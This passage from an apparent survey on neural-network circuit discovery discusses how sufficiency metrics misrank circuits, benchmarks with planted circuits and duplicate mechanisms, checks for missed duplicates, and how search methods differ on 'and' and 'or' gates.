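Sufficiency scores can rank the worse of two circuits higher, even when the circuits are the same size. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits found by the same method for four tasks in pretrained models. They called a circuit better if it more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts. KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 18 per cent of pairs when they ablated with values from other prompts, 28 per cent with averages and 41 per cent with zeros. Part of this increase comes from their definition, because they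 always used values from other prompts to judge which circuit was better. With that kind of ablation, choosing the worse circuit usually lowered agreement with the full model by only one or two points.

### Planted mechanisms and planted duplicates

A planted circuit gives a more trustworthy reference list, but usually because its makers have removed the duplicates. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they replaced a circuit component's activation with one from another input and required the output to change accordingly. A duplicate elsewhere in the model would still carry the old value and interfere with that change, so training discourages duplicates. They also swapped activations outside the circuit and penalised any effect on the output. These models can show whether a method finds the planted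 mechanism, but they reveal little about how it handles redundancy. Duplicate neurons could still survive inside a single MLP, because the planted circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs.

Even models with planted circuits contain alternative circuits that give the full model's answer about as often. In ten of these models, Geng and colleagues found that the planted circuits gave the full model's answer 97.3 to 100 per cent of the time. Circuits of the same size from a search with integrated gradients averaged 99.7 to 100 per cent, and the search returned at least 25 different ones for each model.

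In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) planted duplicate mechanisms in a toy transformer. They trained it to copy a number and randomly switched off one of its two attention layers during training, so that each layer learned to do the job alone. Their method splits the weights into simple pieces and searches for the fewest pieces that reproduce the output. It missed many of the duplicates, as one would expect from a method that favors small sets. If someone tried to erase a fact from a model, a missed copy could keep the fact available.

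They also devised a check for missing duplicates. If the recovered circuit lacks a piece's duplicate, deleting that piece should do little harm in the full model and more harm in the circuit. The check worked in the toy model and found some signs of missing pieces in a small language model's circuit for CSS, the code that styles web pages. It applies only when the duplicate makes up for nearly all the damage from the deletion.

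Another test is to remove a circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models, found no compact replacement, and presents this as evidence that the circuit isn't one of many equivalents. But the result is evidence only against alternatives that share no edges with the original. In Pythia, many different circuits worked, yet removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero because they had essential edges in common.

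The type of search also determines which duplicates a method can find. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compared methods on "and" gates, "or" gates and gates whose inputs add up, and checked its analysis in a one-layer transformer. As with deleting and activating neurons, each approach misses something. Methods that damage an intact run find at best part of an "or" gate, and methods that repair a damaged run find at best part of an "and" gate. Linear estimates of either method miss the corresponding gate entirely. A benchmark with only one kind of gate would therefore favour one kind of method.

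Toy models with planted duplicates are useful because real models offer little to check a neuron ranking against. Gong and colleagues point out that documented labels for backups exist only for the name task in GPT-2 small, and those labels are for attention heads rather than neurons. A benchmark for neuron rankings could plant several copies of a mechanism and separately score whether the selected neurons are sufficient and what share of the copies they include. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, already reports sufficiency and overlap separately because the two need not agree.
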